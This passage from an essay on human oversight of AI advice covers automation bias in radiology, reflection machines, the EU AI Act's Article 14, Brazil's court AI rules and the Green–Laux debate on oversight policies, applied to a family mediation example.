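Language models can also explain their advice, which might help people catch mistakes in it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms.

| | Diagnosis only | List of five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
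|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Radiologists followed the model when its diagnosis was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain and the only statistically significant one. However, the model was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so these radiologists had better advice as well as a better explanation. One analysis that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Another found no significant benefit, but it included only cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, and so excluded the cases where the format was most likely to matter.

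The bottom row gives less reason to hope that explanations will prevent automation bias. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw no explanation. Those who saw the list of five did much worse, though the comparison is rough because the model's errors fell on different cases in each format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. If they are right, a mediator who asks AI for ten settlement options may be less likely to think of others.

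An explanation probably helps most when it makes the advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. Withholding part of the explanation so that people work out the rest seems less useful than giving all of it. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations did better.

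### Machines that ask questions

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx argue that people in high-stakes roles have a duty to weigh contrary evidence. They favour a "reflection machine", an idea they take from Haselager and colleagues, which asks the user why the system might have made its recommendation, what else could explain the facts and what the system may have overlooked. They also support "defeaters", which display evidence against the advice. If a system diagnoses one condition, a defeater might show the laboratory results that point to another.

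They report no test of either tool. They cite work by Wingerter and colleagues as suggesting that such prompts can strengthen users' critical thinking, but they say only that the prompts could reduce automation bias. The case for reflection machines therefore rests mostly on argument.

One objection is that people might defer to the reflection machine too. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that the machine does not state facts, so there is less to defer to. This is only partly convincing, because a question can carry an assumption. Asking the bakery mediator what price would be fair to both sisters, for example, presupposes that they will sell. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that users may come to answer the questions mechanically, and that the tool is unsuitable where decisions take seconds. They hope that unpredictable follow-up questions will keep people engaged. Researchers could test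 this by planting errors and comparing a reflection machine with a simple delay.

### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, especially when the system recommends decisions. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

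The evidence so far suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard. The doctors in Qazi's first trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Vicente and Matute also point out that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. A developer could try to comply with a line of text about automation bias or with a tested forcing design, which would probably have very different effects.

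The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a case. It also includes AI used "in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution, which means settling disputes outside court. The preamble limits the second use to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties.

This wording fits arbitration, where a private decision-maker issues a ruling, better than mediation. A signed settlement usually has legal effects, but a mediator does not apply the law to reach it. A tool that predicts what a court would award seems more likely to count as high-risk than one that summarises the parties' statements, partly because the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work. A tool that infers what a party really needs resembles a judge's work least, but it could influence a mediation more than either of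 the others.

The oversight duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation has postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The duties themselves are unchanged, and a separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. The European Parliament expects the whole Act to be in effect in 2028, according to its timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment only buys time.

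### Brazil's rules for courts

Brazil has rules specifically for AI in the courts. Resolution 615/2025 of the National Council of Justice, which oversees the running of the judiciary, requires human supervision of AI, bans any system that makes it harder for a person to check the output, and sets up a national committee on the subject. Like Article 14, the ban applies to the system's design. It is useful because a judge cannot properly review a recommendation if the software hides its basis or makes it hard to change.

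The resolution does not cover private mediation. Wolters Kluwer's *The Ethics of the Co-Pilot*, by a member of a Brazilian committee drafting guidelines for mediators, argues that most existing rules suit judges and arbitrators better than mediators. In mediation, the person meant to supervise the AI is also running the session. A court can ask a second judge to review a decision, but in mediation there is usually no second mediator who heard what a party said in caucus.

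### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight that most of the policies expect. The rules then legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can answer criticism of its model by saying that a person makes the final decision. They also shift blame from the agency and the vendor to that person.

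Tom, the insurance reviewer with four minutes for each file, shows how this could happen. His signature would satisfy a rule that a person must approve every decision. If a patient came to harm, the company could defend itself by pointing to the signature and saying that Tom should have read the notes, whereas without the rule it would have to defend the model.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their planned oversight works. The public would be able to review the justification and evidence before an agency adopts the system.

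Defenders of oversight rules accept much of the diagnosis. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux agrees that overseers are often unreliable, because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. But he argues that democracies have long dealt with fallible officials by building distrust into their institutions, and that the same approach can make oversight more effective. For instance, an organisation could require overseers to justify their decisions and have others scrutinise them.

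The evidence from Allegheny County also counts against a sweeping version of Green's claim. Call workers there could open the family's records and depart from the score, and they often corrected it when it was too low. The case of the reviewers who approved racially biased shortlists supports his claim, since each list looked reasonable and the bias appeared only across many of them. Whether people can supervise a system seems to depend on what they can see and how much time and freedom they have.

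Green and Laux therefore disagree mainly about what should happen while it is uncertain whether people make good overseers. A rule that only requires a human overseer lets an agency use the system until someone shows that the oversight has failed, which the people harmed may be unable to do. Green would make the agency show first that the oversight works. His approach is slower and more expensive, and could delay systems that would help people, as the Colorado tool seems to have helped children. But it is practical, because an agency can plant errors in a trial run and count how many its staff catch. It seems a reasonable requirement for decisions as serious as removing a child or ending someone's care.

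### Protecting attention to emotion and culture

An agency cannot run that test in the same way when nobody knows the right answer. The remedies also differ in how well they suit a mediator trying to interpret the elder sister's silence.

A warning light is probably the least suitable remedy. The rating models would have no information about the caucus, and they may share the Western leanings that researchers have found in several language models. If the adviser recommends pressing the elder sister for a clear yes or no, which would insult her, the models may all rate the advice as sound and turn the light green.

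Step-by-step reasoning has a similar weakness, because it can follow soundly from the documents and still miss what matters. It would help more if it began by listing what the model had been given. In the experiment on forecasting product sales, people made better use of their own knowledge when they knew which inputs the algorithm had. A note that the model has seen the accounts and two written statements, but nothing from the private meetings, could remind the mediator of the spring deadline.

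Judging before seeing the AI's proposal looks more promising. The mediator could first write down what each sister needs, what she seems to feel and what remains unclear. Yan's results suggest that this kind of step can protect judgements that depend on context. But Yan's trainees read written scenarios and chose from four plans and four reasons, which is much easier than reading a face. The note could also anchor the mediator, who after writing "resentful" may find it harder to see that the elder sister is grieving. It would be safer to record what the sister did as well as what it might mean.

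Some evidence suggests that the people affected also prefer this order. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine visits to an eye doctor. In the first experiment (489 people), participants trusted the doctor's decision less when an AI had suggested a diagnosis than when it had only highlighted features of the image (5.00 compared with 5.37 out of 7). They also felt more strongly that the decision neglected what was unique about them (3.24 compared with 2.93). In the second experiment (570 people), these differences appeared when the doctor looked at the image and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor had first assessed the image alone.

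These effects are small, and they concern how the doctor seemed to imaginary patients, not how attentive any doctor was. They still matter for mediation, where a party who feels treated as just another case can walk out. A mediator could truthfully tell the sisters, "I wrote down my own view before I looked at the AI's." That would mean little if writing the note had become a formality, which is a real danger for someone who mediates several disputes a day.
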